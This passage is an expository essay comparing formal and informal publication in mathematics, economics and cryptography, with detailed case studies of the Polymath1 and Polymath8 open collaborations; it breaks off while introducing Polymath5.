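# Research outside journals in mathematics, economics and cryptography, compared with the forums of alignment research

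## What formal and informal publication do

Researchers publish their results formally or informally. In formal publication, a journal or conference accepts a paper after experts chosen by its editors have reviewed it, and the accepted text then stays fixed and citable. Informal publication is anything authors make public without such acceptance, including blog posts, web forum posts, preprints and working papers. Mathematicians, economists and cryptographers use both and usually publish informally first, so colleagues may read a result, build on it or refute it a year or more before it appears in a journal. Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, relies more on informal publication, and much of it appears on a web forum called the Alignment Forum.

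### The four functions

The usual scheme for comparing formal and informal publication comes from a 1997 conference paper by Hans Roosendaal and Peter Geurts. Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet restate it in *Integration of Information for Research and Education* (2002) as four functions of scientific communication. Registration fixes who claimed a result and when. Certification is a public judgement, by someone other than the author, that the work meets a standard. Awareness means that other researchers learn of the work, and archiving keeps it available to later readers. In *Rethinking Scholarly Communication* (2004), Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues list a fifth function, rewarding, and credit it to the same 1997 paper, although Roosendaal and Geurts count only four. Rewarding still matters, because a researcher who gets no credit for checking other people's work has less reason to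 do it.

Mabe (2009), in *Scholarly Publishing*, writing from the publishers' trade association, traces all four functions to *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal that Henry Oldenburg founded in London in March 1665. Experimenters did not want to share a discovery until their priority was secure, so Oldenburg printed the author's name and the date he received the manuscript. The Council of the Royal Society reviewed the contributions and approved a selection, which Mabe counts as the first recorded peer review. The monthly issues spread the news and accumulated into a record. With paper journals, these functions were hard to separate. Van de Sompel and colleagues observe that archiving was the only one ever carried out by many parties at once, since every library kept its own copy.

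### One theorem in four places

A hypothetical mathematician, Ruth Adler, proves that five colours suffice for every map of a certain kind and sends a 30-page proof to a journal on 3 March. The journal records the date, which will settle who was first if a rival submits the same theorem in May. An editor asks a senior colleague whether the result matters and then a referee whether the proof holds. The referee gets stuck on page 17, Adler fills the gap, and the editor accepts the paper the following spring. Subscribers see it, indexing services list it, and libraries and the publisher keep it. Adler has dealt only with the journal and received all four services: registration, certification, awareness and archiving. However, awareness had to wait for certification, which is the slowest of the four.

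The same 30 pages would have fared differently elsewhere:

| | Registration | Certification | Awareness | Archiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Date the journal received the manuscript | Referee's report, editor's acceptance | Subscribers, indexes | Libraries and publisher |
| Preprint on a public archive | Date stamp at submission | Light screening, no check of the proof | Daily alerts, search engines | Permanent identifier, earlier versions kept |
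| Blog post | Date on the page, under the author's control | None, unless readers supply it in comments | The blog's readers and whoever links to it | As long as the author keeps the site up |
| Forum post | Date the forum recorded | Votes and comments from members | The forum's front page | As long as the operators keep the forum up |

The preprint row is open to dispute. Van de Sompel (2000) said that preprints provide registration and awareness but not certification or archiving. Four years later, he and his colleagues credited arXiv, the archive that mathematicians and physicists use, with a part in all four. Its archiving relied on mirror copies, and its "basic form of certification" relied on volunteers who filter submissions and established researchers who endorse newcomers. This certification is basic because a moderator can decide that Adler's manuscript looks like mathematics without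 judging whether her theorem is true.

Certification can also come from readers. Roosendaal and colleagues distinguish an author system, in which work is submitted and accepted before publication, from a reader system, in which work is published first and readers judge it afterwards. They worry that in a reader system readers would have no assurance of quality in advance, somebody would have to build new filters, and authors might stay away for fear of public rejection. They also ask who would select the reviewer, since the author should not and the reader cannot. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they hold that even in the author system, certification marks a statement as worth further criticism and does not guarantee its truth.

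Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2001) suggested that the distinction between formal and informal communication was becoming "less useful". That now looks right for registration, awareness and archiving, at least where a field has a well-run preprint server, but the two still differ in certification.

### How experts check a paper

In peer review, an editor sends a submitted paper to experts in the same field, called referees, and uses their advice to decide whether to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. According to Mabe, journals commonly use two or more referees. Mathematics journals often use only one because refereeing takes so much work. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals. The interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, compared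 with reported times of two to six hours in other disciplines, and one said that 50 hours was not unusual. Referees seldom check a paper line by line. They look for the step where earlier attempts at the problem got stuck, study it closely and pass over passages that seem plausible.

In most mathematics journals, the referee knows who wrote the paper, but the author does not know who the referee is. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) calls this "single anonymized". Some journals also hide the author's name (double anonymized), but if the paper has a preprint, the referee can look up who wrote it.

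Greiffenhagen's editors did not believe that acceptance makes a theorem certain; one said that it "adds a bit of certainty". Sometimes it adds a lot, as with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. While the proof was under review, the referee Nick Katz emailed Wiles questions, and one of them exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had not noticed the flaw when he listened to Wiles lecture on the proof, but as a referee he had to stop at whatever he could not follow.

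A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It catches the gaps that worry referees, but people still have to translate the proof first and confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the author meant. Computer checking was not yet routine for published proofs when Greiffenhagen wrote.

Cryptographers can also check a scheme through cryptanalysis, which means trying to defeat it. A break is an attack that takes much less work than the designers claimed any attack would need. The attacker doesn't have to follow the designers' whole argument, because a program that recovers the secret key is enough to prove the break. Economists have no check this decisive. A colleague can rerun the statistics if the authors share their data and code, but a successful rerun doesn't show whether the assumptions behind the numbers were sound.

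### The usual route in each field

Mathematicians generally post a preprint first and publish in a journal later. A preprint is a complete paper that its author puts in a public archive before or without peer review. Mathematicians post theirs on arXiv, which opened in 1991, and many receive a daily alert of new papers in their subject. Greiffenhagen cites a study in which mathematics papers appeared in journals more than a year after their preprints, the longest delay of any discipline, compared with less than half a year in physics. For articles published in *Advances in Mathematics* between 1996 and 2012, *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) gives 17 months as the most common gap.

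The top journals judge a paper's importance before they check its correctness. In a companion article, Greiffenhagen (2023) reports that editors ask senior mathematicians for "quick opinions" on importance and commission the time-consuming check of correctness only if the answers are favourable. A correct but minor theorem can therefore be rejected before anyone has read the proof, so a rejection is not evidence of an error.

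Economists issue a working paper, their version of a preprint, usually in a numbered series run by an institution such as the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They present it at seminars, revise it and submit it to journals, where it may spend years. Other economists cite the working paper in the meantime.

Cryptographers post papers to the Cryptology ePrint Archive (ePrint), the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), and then typically submit them to a conference. Conference proceedings, the collected papers that a conference has accepted, count as formal publication in cryptography because a committee of experts reviews the submissions. Committees have to rank papers against each other for a fixed number of slots, as IACR (2022) explained in a proposal for a new journal without such limits. Sound papers that miss a slot go through review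 again elsewhere, and according to the proposal, six, nine or more people have usually reviewed a paper by the time a conference accepts it.

Informal publication is under strain. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) attributes part of the rise to AI tools and announces a new limit, from 1 October 2026, on how often an author may submit. In some cases arXiv now requires certification before posting, which reverses the usual order. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. ETV Bharat (2026) describes a one-year ban for authors who post AI-generated material without checking it, after which they may post only what a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted.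 Other authors can still post ordinary research papers without peer review.

### Five questions to ask of a case

An expert refuted one blog post within days, while one working paper stood uncorrected for years. Both were informal publications, so that label explains little. It is more useful to ask how much effort a check took, who had a reason to do it, how quickly errors surfaced, whether the correction stayed attached to the claim, and what formal publication added.

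The effort needed to check a result varies greatly even within one field. A reader may need only minutes to verify a single counterexample that refutes a false theorem, while two referees spent a whole summer on Wiles's proof. A vague claim is harder to check because the checker must first work out what it says, and the author can reply that he meant something else.

Greiffenhagen's editors said that mistakes typically come to light when somebody tries to use a result or prove it another way, and one thought that authors find most of their own mistakes. An error in a paper nobody uses can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. Some mathematicians conclude that refereeing is unnecessary, because people will test the important papers anyway and mistakes in the others do no harm. Most of the editors disagreed, and one valued review because it means that at least one person reads the paper, though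 he admitted to exaggerating. The case for doing without referees also looks weaker outside mathematics. A government can act on an economic estimate without working through it, in which case using the result does not test it.

Speed is the easiest of the five to measure and also the easiest to misread. Journals commonly print the dates they received and accepted a paper, and preprint servers date each version, so one can often count the days between a claim and its refutation. But this count omits errors that nobody has found yet. A run of famous refutations within a week shows how quickly researchers in a field can find errors when they are paying attention, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly they find errors in ordinary papers.

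Readers can easily miss a correction that isn't attached to the work it corrects. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, any replacement or withdrawal creates a new numbered version under the same permanent identifier, and earlier versions stay public. The biology server bioRxiv goes further. Its policy in *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) is to label the withdrawn article, give the reason, watermark the earlier PDFs and add "Withdrawn" to the title, so that the warning also appears in search results. A comment under a blog post does not mark the post itself, even if it refutes the post's argument, and a reader who follows a citation may never scroll down to it. Journal readers can miss problems too. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a doctoral student who presented his result at the blackboard and turned out to have relied on a published paper with a mistake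 in it. In another editor's case, an outsider would have had no way of knowing that specialists doubted a submitted result but had not yet found the error. The editor could get nobody to comment on the submission and learned of the doubts at a party.

To see what formal publication added, one has to compare the text before and after review and check who found the faults. If a referee found them, the journal improved the result itself. If outsiders had already found them all, the journal added clearer exposition, credit for the author and certification that the result is correct. That certification still matters in practice, because some mathematics journals refuse a paper that relies on a result no journal has yet accepted. A theorem that every specialist believes can therefore delay other people's papers until a journal accepts it.

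## The first Polymath project: a theorem proved in blog comments

In February and March 2009, a few dozen people worked out a new proof of a difficult theorem in the comments on two blogs. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, started the discussion and let anyone read it or join in. He called it Polymath1, and people now use "Polymath project" for any attempt to solve a mathematical problem openly in blog comments and on a wiki. Most of the comments are still online, so researchers have been able to study how the participants reached the proof, including their wrong turns.

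### Gowers's rules

On 26 January the physicist Michael Nielsen, who was writing a book on how the internet would change science, posted a talk on his blog predicting much larger scientific collaborations than any yet seen. Gowers replied on his own blog the next day with a post titled "Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?", in which he offered to find out by experiment and listed twelve ground rules. According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, a sociological study of the project, Gowers expanded the rules to fifteen after several days of comments from Nielsen, the Fields medallist Terence Tao and others.

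The most important rule was that a comment should be short and express a single idea, or only the germ of one, as Rehmeyer (2010) summarises it in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*. Gowers welcomed incomplete thoughts, and the rules allowed comments to be wrong. He asked people to put off technical work until it was clearly necessary, and not to go away and calculate on paper before commenting, because he wanted everyone to see how the others were thinking. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes a later wording of the rules that asks for a "quantum of progress" in each comment. Gowers hoped that the group would solve the problem "with no single individual having to think all that hard".

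These rules reverse mathematicians' usual habit of working in private and showing colleagues a finished argument. Someone who posts an idea after ten minutes can learn of a flaw from a stranger before spending a week on the idea. But everyone can also see the mistake and who made it.

### The theorem

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem (DHJ), which is about how much of a grid one can fill without completing a line. Take a 3-by-3 grid and label each cell with two digits, the row and then the column, so that 23 is the cell in row 2 and column 3. To make a combinatorial line, write a label with the letter x in place of at least one digit, and then set every x to 1, to 2 and to 3 in turn. The grid has seven such lines:

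| Template | Cells | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 11, 12, 13 | Top row |
| 2x | 21, 22, 23 | Middle row |
| 3x | 31, 32, 33 | Bottom row |
| x1 | 11, 21, 31 | Left column |
| x2 | 12, 22, 32 | Middle column |
| x3 | 13, 23, 33 | Right column |
| xx | 11, 22, 33 | Diagonal |

The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) wins at noughts and crosses but isn't a combinatorial line, because every x in a template has to take the same value, and here the first digit rises while the second falls.

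One can fill at most six cells without completing a line, because no row can have more than two filled cells. Leaving out 11, 23 and 32 achieves six, since it breaks every row, every column and the diagonal. Leaving out 12, 23 and 31 would also break every row and column, but it would leave the diagonal complete.

The same definitions work for labels with n digits, which one can picture as the cells of an n-dimensional grid. There are 3ⁿ of them. The project's main paper, Polymath (2009), in *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, lists the size of the largest line-free set for up to six digits:

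| Digits in each label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the grid | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |
| Largest line-free set | 2 | 6 | 18 | 52 | 150 | 450 |
| Share of the grid | 67% | 67% | 67% | 64% | 62% | 62% |

DHJ states that this share approaches zero as n grows. For any fraction δ greater than zero, once n is large enough, every set of at least δ × 3ⁿ cells contains a combinatorial line. The full theorem extends this to labels written with any fixed number k of different digits. Gowers proposed starting with k = 3, the first difficult case.

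### Why mathematicians wanted a second proof

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the theorem in full in 1991. They used ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run when the same rule is applied to them repeatedly. Their proof depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving any way to construct them. The proof therefore shows that a large enough n exists but cannot, even in principle, give a figure for it.

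Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof that works directly with finite grids and counts cells. For a long time mathematicians could prove DHJ and several related theorems only by ergodic methods. By 2009 they had found finite proofs of many of the related theorems, and Polymath describes DHJ as a key goal of that programme.

A new proof would also give a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, which says that for any fixed fraction and any length, if N is large enough, every set containing that fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to N includes an evenly spaced sequence of that length. Reading the labels as numbers shows the connection. The template 1x2x gives 1121, 1222 and 1323, each 101 more than the last, and every other combinatorial line gives evenly spaced numbers in the same way. The full argument writes the numbers in base k so that every number in the range has a label. *Gowers's Polymath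 Experiment* (2009) quotes Tao giving this connection as one of his reasons for joining. He and Ben Green had used Szemerédi's theorem to show that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of every length.

The problem also suited an experiment because partial failure would still be informative. Gowers had outlined a strategy, and he would count the project as a success if it produced a good explanation of why the strategy could not work. Even by that standard, he put the chances of success at "substantially less than 100%".

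### Thirty-seven days of comments

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February with 38 brief observations about the problem. The first comment came seven hours later, according to Prospect's *go figure*. The news service of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA 2009) reported that the first replies came from the Vancouver mathematician József Solymosi, the Arizona high-school teacher Jason Dyer, and Tao. By the end of the first day, six people had written 24 comments. Nielsen (2010) records in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"* that they were Dyer, a graduate student and four professors, and that they lived in four countries.

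Four days after the opening, Tao started a parallel thread on his own blog to work out the sizes of the largest line-free sets for small n, which are listed in the table above. The thread soon became a separate project, and its participants went on to study Moser numbers, the sizes of the largest sets without a geometric line. Geometric lines include those in which some digits rise while others fall, so both diagonals of the 3-by-3 grid count.

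Nielsen's *Update on the polymath project* counted nearly 300 substantive comments in the first week, and keeping them in order took effort. WordPress listed comments by time, so replies to one idea landed among replies to another. Gowers numbered the comments so people could refer to them. When the discussion split into several threads, he and Tao started numbering each one at a new multiple of 100. They also summarised a thread after about 100 comments, and Nielsen had set up a wiki for background material. On 24 February Gowers wrote "Got it!" and promised the details in an hour, after his lecture. He said they would be comment 812 if nobody else had commented by then.

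The participants proved the theorem with a density-increment argument, a technique Klaus Roth pioneered in his work on evenly spaced sequences of three numbers, rather than with the approach Gowers had proposed. Suppose a set fills a fraction δ of a huge grid and contains no line. One shows that the grid contains a smaller grid of the same kind in which the set is denser, filling at least δ + c, where c depends only on δ. The set has no line there either, so the same step applies. If the original grid is large enough, one can repeat the step until the set would have to fill more than the whole of some smaller grid, which is impossible, so the original set must contain a line.

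The hard part is finding the denser grid. Participants usually needed an intermediate set with a simple structure, which they could cut into smaller grids. Ergodic theory partly inspired one piece of the argument, even though the aim was to do without it. Once the participants had proved the theorem for k = 3, they were surprised to find the extension to every k straightforward. In all four earlier proofs of Szemerédi's theorem, going beyond sequences of three numbers had been much harder.

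On 10 March Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The proof covered the full theorem and gave the first explicit bounds, though these are enormous. For k = 3, it guarantees a line once n is as large as a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows in proportion to 1/δ². A tower of four 2s equals 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

### A teacher's puzzle

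Jason Dyer could not follow all of the advanced arguments, so he looked at Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about coins laid out in a triangle. *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011) reports that Dyer and others suspected a link between the puzzle and DHJ. They were wrong about how the two were related, but Dyer's work on the puzzle still contributed significantly to the final proof.

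There is a link, and counting digits reveals it. Each label gets a coin whose position depends only on how many 1s, 2s and 3s the label contains. In the 3-by-3 grid, 12 and 21 share a coin because each has one 1 and one 2, so the nine cells need only six coins, arranged in a triangle with three on each side. The three labels in any combinatorial line are identical except that the x positions hold all 1s, all 2s or all 3s, so their coins sit at the corners of an upright equilateral triangle.

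So if one removes enough coins to leave no upright triangle, the labels of the remaining coins contain no line. Removing the coin for 11 and the coin shared by 23 and 32 does this, and leaves the six-cell set found earlier. For larger n, the same method produces large line-free sets, which participants in Tao's thread were looking for. But the puzzle cannot describe every line-free set, since one may include 12 and leave out 21. Solving the puzzle therefore could not show that all line-free sets are small, as DHJ requires.

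In ordinary research this idea would probably have gone unrecorded, since few people publish a puzzle whose connection to a theorem turned out to be different from the one they expected. On the blog, others could correct the idea and keep the useful part.

### How massive was it?

Estimates of the number of contributors range from 23 to 133, mainly because people counted different things. The lowest comes from Nielsen's *The Polymath project* (2009), written on 20 March, seven weeks after the start. He counted everyone credited with a notable mathematical contribution in a wiki timeline that participants compiled under Tao's lead. He warned that a timeline has substantial limitations as a measure of contributions. His later essay covers the 37 days up to Gowers's announcement.

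The computer scientists Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, mapped a larger set of comments as a network and ranked each comment by its importance to the final proof. The highest figure comes from *an analysis of polymath 1*, an informal study that uses a wider definition of contributor and covers a longer period.

| Source | Period | Comments | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
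| Nielsen, from the timeline | First seven weeks | Over 1,000 | 23 |
| Nielsen, up to the announcement | 37 days | About 800 | 27 |
| Cranshaw and Kittur | Whole comment network | 1,228 | 39 |
| *an analysis of polymath 1* | 112 days | Over 1,270 | 133 |

The 800 comments in Nielsen's later count contain 170,000 words, an average of more than 200 words each. This is a lot for a single idea, and Barany also found that many comments were longer and more detailed than Gowers had intended. Participants, he found, treated the ban on private calculation as a guiding principle rather than a strict rule.

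A few people did most of the writing, with Tao and Gowers commenting most often. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work. But Cranshaw and Kittur found that almost everyone contributed something highly influential, including people who commented only a few times, and that academic seniority did not determine how much a comment mattered. Their ranking is good evidence that the discussion drew on these occasional comments, but weaker evidence that the proof needed them, because the regulars might have had the same ideas a few days later.

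It is harder to tell how much the project owed to its two leaders. Cranshaw thought that their fame attracted people, since a graduate student would rarely get the chance to work with either of them. Tao replied that a project needs only someone willing to spend time and energy on keeping the discussion coherent. Barany, who read the threads closely instead of counting comments, found that the two men's running assessments strongly shaped which ideas the others pursued. A comparison with easier problems also suggests that the leaders mattered. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared Polymath research discussions with spin-offs in which people solved Olympiad problems, and found that far fewer people accounted for most of the activity when the problem was real research. Because Gowers and Tao brought both fame and work to the project,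 this evidence can't separate the effects of the two.

Instead of relying on leaders, a project could let readers pick out the best comments. Cranshaw suggested ranking comments or letting users vote on them. Kloumann and colleagues tested something similar, whether the comments that participants had marked as highlights could be identified. Their best algorithms did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. A comment's text was more useful for identifying highlights than the comments around it, including the replies. This gives some reason to doubt that a busy thread marks an important idea, although votes are a different kind of reaction from replies.

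Anyone could take part, but Barany found a strong bias towards mathematicians who already read and wrote blogs, because the project moved so fast that others missed it. Barany himself first heard of it in July 2009, although he had a degree in mathematics, had visited Tao's blog and was studying at Cambridge while Gowers ran the project there. When he began his study that November, he already knew the outcome and people had edited or removed some of the posts, so he was cautious about reconstructing what it had been like to take part.

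Gowers did not think the project had become massive. On 10 March he wrote that he had expected dozens of contributors, but "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". He was more enthusiastic about the method. A few days into the project, he said it was to ordinary research as driving a car is to pushing one, and he later said that reading other people's comments prompted ideas he might not have had otherwise.

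Nielsen defended the project's size by comparing it with Linux and Wikipedia at a similar age. Six months after Linus Torvalds announced Linux, its activists' mailing list had 196 members, most of them only watching. But Linux and Wikipedia had aims broad enough to keep attracting people for years, whereas Polymath1 set out to prove one theorem and reached that goal in six weeks. Its 133 contributors made it a very large collaboration for mathematics, but calling it massive overstates its size.

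### From threads to papers

The announcement of 10 March came without a paper. Participants still had to extract a proof from hundreds of comments, and Scientific American reported that having the argument so scattered slowed the work. Two overlapping groups did the writing over several months. One posted a preprint of the DHJ proof in October 2009. The other wrote up the results from Tao's thread as "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers", which appeared in 2010 in a volume for Endre Szemerédi's birthday. Solymosi, one of the first to comment on Gowers's post, was an editor of the volume, so the paper's acceptance was less independent than it would have been at a journal.

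Both papers name D. H. J. Polymath as the author, and the initials are those of the theorem. Gowers had suggested a collective pseudonym in his original post. Polymath attributes the choice to the open way the participants worked and refers readers to the blog for a record of the whole thought process. Readers can look up who had an idea there and when, though the dates are not perfectly reliable, since Gowers once noticed WordPress putting the wrong date on a post.

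A pseudonym avoids the problem of ordering dozens of names, but it makes it harder for contributors to use the credit. This matters more to a graduate student applying for a job than to Gowers or Tao, and Nielsen asked how young scientists should report their part in such work. A reader of his essay also worried that someone who posts a good question openly may see a more experienced researcher answer it first. Not every journal accepts a pseudonym, either. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that one journal asked for the authors' real names and affiliations for a paper from a later project.

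The project's openness was tested early, when the mathematician Tim Austin released a preprint before the participants had written up their proof. The preprint gave another proof of DHJ, an ergodic one, and drew on some of the blog comments. Austin cited Polymath1 as crucial to his work, and the participants mentioned his proof in their own paper, so citation worked as it does between journal articles.

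*Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, published the main paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath 2012), more than two years after the preprint. Journals normally keep referees' reports confidential, but one small correction is visible in the abstract. The original Hales–Jewett theorem is about grids whose cells have been coloured. It states that every colouring of a large enough grid contains a monochromatic combinatorial line, meaning one whose cells all have the same colour. The preprint's abstract omitted the word "monochromatic", which the journal's version added. Without that word the statement is trivially true, since the whole grid contains combinatorial lines whatever its colours. The body of the preprint already had the theorem right, and a referee, an author or a copy editor could have noticed the omission.

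The theorem had already been proved in 1991, so acceptance by the *Annals* certified the new proof and its bounds. Other mathematicians also worked through the argument in detail. Klazar (2012), in *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, wrote out the proof to understand it and called it remarkable. *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, also from 2012, follows the same strategy but places a crucial step in a more general framework, which makes the proof significantly shorter to explain.

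## Later open collaborations in mathematics

After Polymath1, mathematicians tried the same method on other problems. The Polymath wiki lists sixteen numbered projects proposed between 2009 and 2018. Some produced a paper, while others drew as many comments at the start but then became inactive. The eighth, on gaps between prime numbers, is the best source on what makes a problem easy to share, because ten people who took part in it or followed it wrote accounts afterwards.

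### From 70,000,000 to 4,680

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. The twin prime conjecture makes the same claim for a gap of 2, but before Zhang nobody had proved it for any fixed gap. *Annals of Mathematics* refereed and accepted his paper before the result was publicized. In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, a collection of first-hand accounts, Tao recalls that he was sceptical of the rumour, since many arguments about twin primes had failed and Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. He took it seriously once a friend told him that the journal had accepted the paper after review.

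Zhang had not tried to make his number as small as possible, and other mathematicians soon started lowering it:

| Bound | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang | May 2013 |
| 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko, in a remark on the website MathOverflow | A week later |
| 59,874,594 | Trudgian, in a short preprint | A week after that |
| 59,470,640 | Scott Morrison, in a blog post | 30 May 2013 |
| 4,680 | Polymath8, first phase | Summer 2013 |
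| 600 | James Maynard | Autumn 2013 |
| 246 | Polymath8, second phase, with Maynard | Spring 2014 |

Readers of Morrison's post began adding improvements in the comments, and in June they agreed to treat the post as the first thread of a new Polymath project.

The work was easy to divide because of how Zhang had reached his bound. He used patterns of k whole numbers, such as (0, 2, 6), which can be shifted by adding the same n to each number. A pattern is admissible if, for every prime p, its numbers miss at least one possible remainder on division by p. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its numbers leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Zhang proved that if an admissible pattern has 3,500,000 numbers, infinitely many of its shifts contain at least two primes. Those primes are no further apart than the first and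 last numbers of the pattern, so the width of the pattern is a bound on the gap.

Finding a narrower pattern with the same k therefore lowers the bound, and this takes a computer search but no knowledge of the rest of the proof. Tao said that the first gains needed only the first two pages of Zhang's paper. Proving the theorem for a smaller k also lowers the bound, but requires improving the harder parts of the argument. By the end of the first phase, k was down to 632, and the narrowest known pattern of 632 numbers had a width of 4,680.

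By mid-June the participants had split into five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Two groups improved Zhang's estimates of how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders, and a third combined the estimates. The fourth turned the result into a value of k, and the fifth found a narrow pattern for that k. For several weeks the bound fell daily. Later, a database at MIT stored the narrowest known pattern for each k up to 5,000, so anyone who lowered k could look up the new bound.

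Progress was measured by a single public number, so newcomers could see immediately whether they had contributed anything. Andrew Sutherland, a computational number theorist at MIT, knew little about Zhang's techniques but saw that the search for narrow patterns was a self-contained problem. He ran some computations and joined when he saw the results. Specialists also contributed work they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Philippe Michel and three colleagues could improve one of Zhang's estimates, and Michel thought that without the project they would most likely never have published the improvement and would have forgotten it.

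However, a participant could help lower the number without understanding the whole proof. Wouter Castryck, who searched for patterns, found this "somewhat uncomfortable" for a co-author. The first paper ran to 163 pages, about three times as long as Zhang's. Emmanuel Kowalski checked it line by line, recomputed every constant and found one minor mistake. The referees then found a few more. Kowalski warned that a paper of this kind could contain serious errors if its authors worked separately and had no leader as strong as Tao. The authors later cut the paper to 107 pages, partly in response to the referees, whose reports they made public through Tao's blog. *Algebra & Number Theory* published it in 2014.

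### Maynard's method

The first phase ended when the participants ran out of ways to tune Zhang's argument. The next advance came from Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate and was working alone. He had avoided work too close to the Polymath project so as not to compete with it. But he then went back to an idea from several months earlier and saw how to get past the obstacles that had stopped him. According to Science News' *Twin primes and prime bunches in mathematicians’ crosshairs*, he announced his result at a workshop in Germany in October 2013 and posted it to arXiv on 19 November.

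Maynard proved his bound of 600 without the estimates that had been the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the Polymath paper. Tao had been reaching similar conclusions independently, though without the same numbers. The two published separately, and Maynard then joined the second phase of the project. Participants made his computer code faster and ran it on more powerful machines, which lowered the bound to 300. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014), a set of notes from early that year, gave the latest figure as 252, and by May the participants had stopped at 246. Assuming an unproved conjecture about the distribution of primes, the bound falls to 6, the width of the pattern (0, 2, 6), which is the lowest this kind of argument can reach.

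When the organisers proposed Polymath8, some people objected that such a prominent project might discourage others from working on the problem. Tao answered that plenty of independent papers had appeared in the following months. Maynard's account gives the objection some support, since he stayed away from the topic for a while. The project benefited from his return, because the final bound of 246 relies on his method and does not use the first phase's estimates.

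### Credit and time

Several participants were surprised by how long they spent on the project. Tao meant to spend a few minutes on it and ended up setting aside a long research project of his own. Sutherland spent most of a summer on it and delayed other work. Both he and Castryck described the fast pace as addictive, and Maynard said that small, visible gains kept encouraging him to continue.

Spending time on the project was riskier for people without permanent jobs. Pace Nielsen (not the Michael Nielsen who wrote about Polymath1) was an assistant professor without tenure. He joined knowing that the work might not count towards tenure, because a committee might not recognise him as a co-author of a paper by "D. H. J. Polymath". He was happy for the credit to go to the pseudonym but still considered himself a co-author. Maynard expected hiring committees to have the same difficulty judging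 his contribution, so he kept other projects going. He also faced less risk than most, since the second phase was closely tied to a result he had published under his own name.

Participants also had to make their mistakes in public. Gergely Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. He did not regret it, and he found that his part in the project got far more attention than his other work. Some of Nielsen's acquaintances said they were impressed by his bravery. These accounts are favorable, but they come from people who stayed or enjoyed watching. Anyone put off by the pace or the publicity is unlikely to have written one.

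### The record of sixteen projects

The Polymath wiki records published results for only four of the sixteen projects, but it omits later papers written under the Polymath pseudonym from Polymath13, on dice, and Polymath15, on a constant related to the Riemann hypothesis.

| Outcome | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a paper of its own | 1, 4, 8, 13, 14, 15 | 6 |
| Contributed ideas to someone else's paper | 5, 7 | 2 |
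| No published result listed | 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 16 | 8 |

The last row is an upper limit on the number of failures, since the wiki gives no outcome for some of these projects, and other people may have used their ideas. For Polymath6, it gives only a proposal date. The first row slightly overstates the method's success, because Polymath4 set out to beat the fastest known procedure for finding large primes without using randomness, and its paper reports a more modest result. Polymath14 was the quickest success. In December 2017, its participants took five days to settle a question about ways of measuring length in the algebraic structures called groups.

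According to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, several of the stalled projects began with as much activity as the successful ones. Their participants then met obstacles that nobody could overcome, and too few people kept commenting.

Sutherland named four features that had helped Polymath8: a famous problem, a number that measured progress, parts that people could work on separately, and a capable leader. He thought these were enough for Polymath8 but did not claim that every project needs them. Polymath1 had no such number and still succeeded. Polymath6 and Polymath10 did have one, since each tried to improve a known bound, but the wiki lists no result for either. Polymath8 probably did better because Zhang had just published a new proof full of steps that nobody had tried to improve, so participants could gain a little by adjusting any one of them. People who work on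 an older bound may have already used up the easy adjustments, in which case they need a new idea before they can divide the work. With so few projects, it is hard to separate the effect of starting from a new proof from the effect of having Tao in charge.

### A stalled project and an overlay journal

Polymath5 shows why it matters that a failed project leaves a public record. The project worked on a question by Paul Erdős about infinite lists of +1s and −1s. For any step d, one can add up the entries at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping anywhere. Erdős asked whether every list has such sums arbitrarily far from zero. In the list +1, −1, +1, −1, …, the sums for d = 1 are always 0 or 1, but for d = 2 every entry added is −1, so the sums fall without limit.

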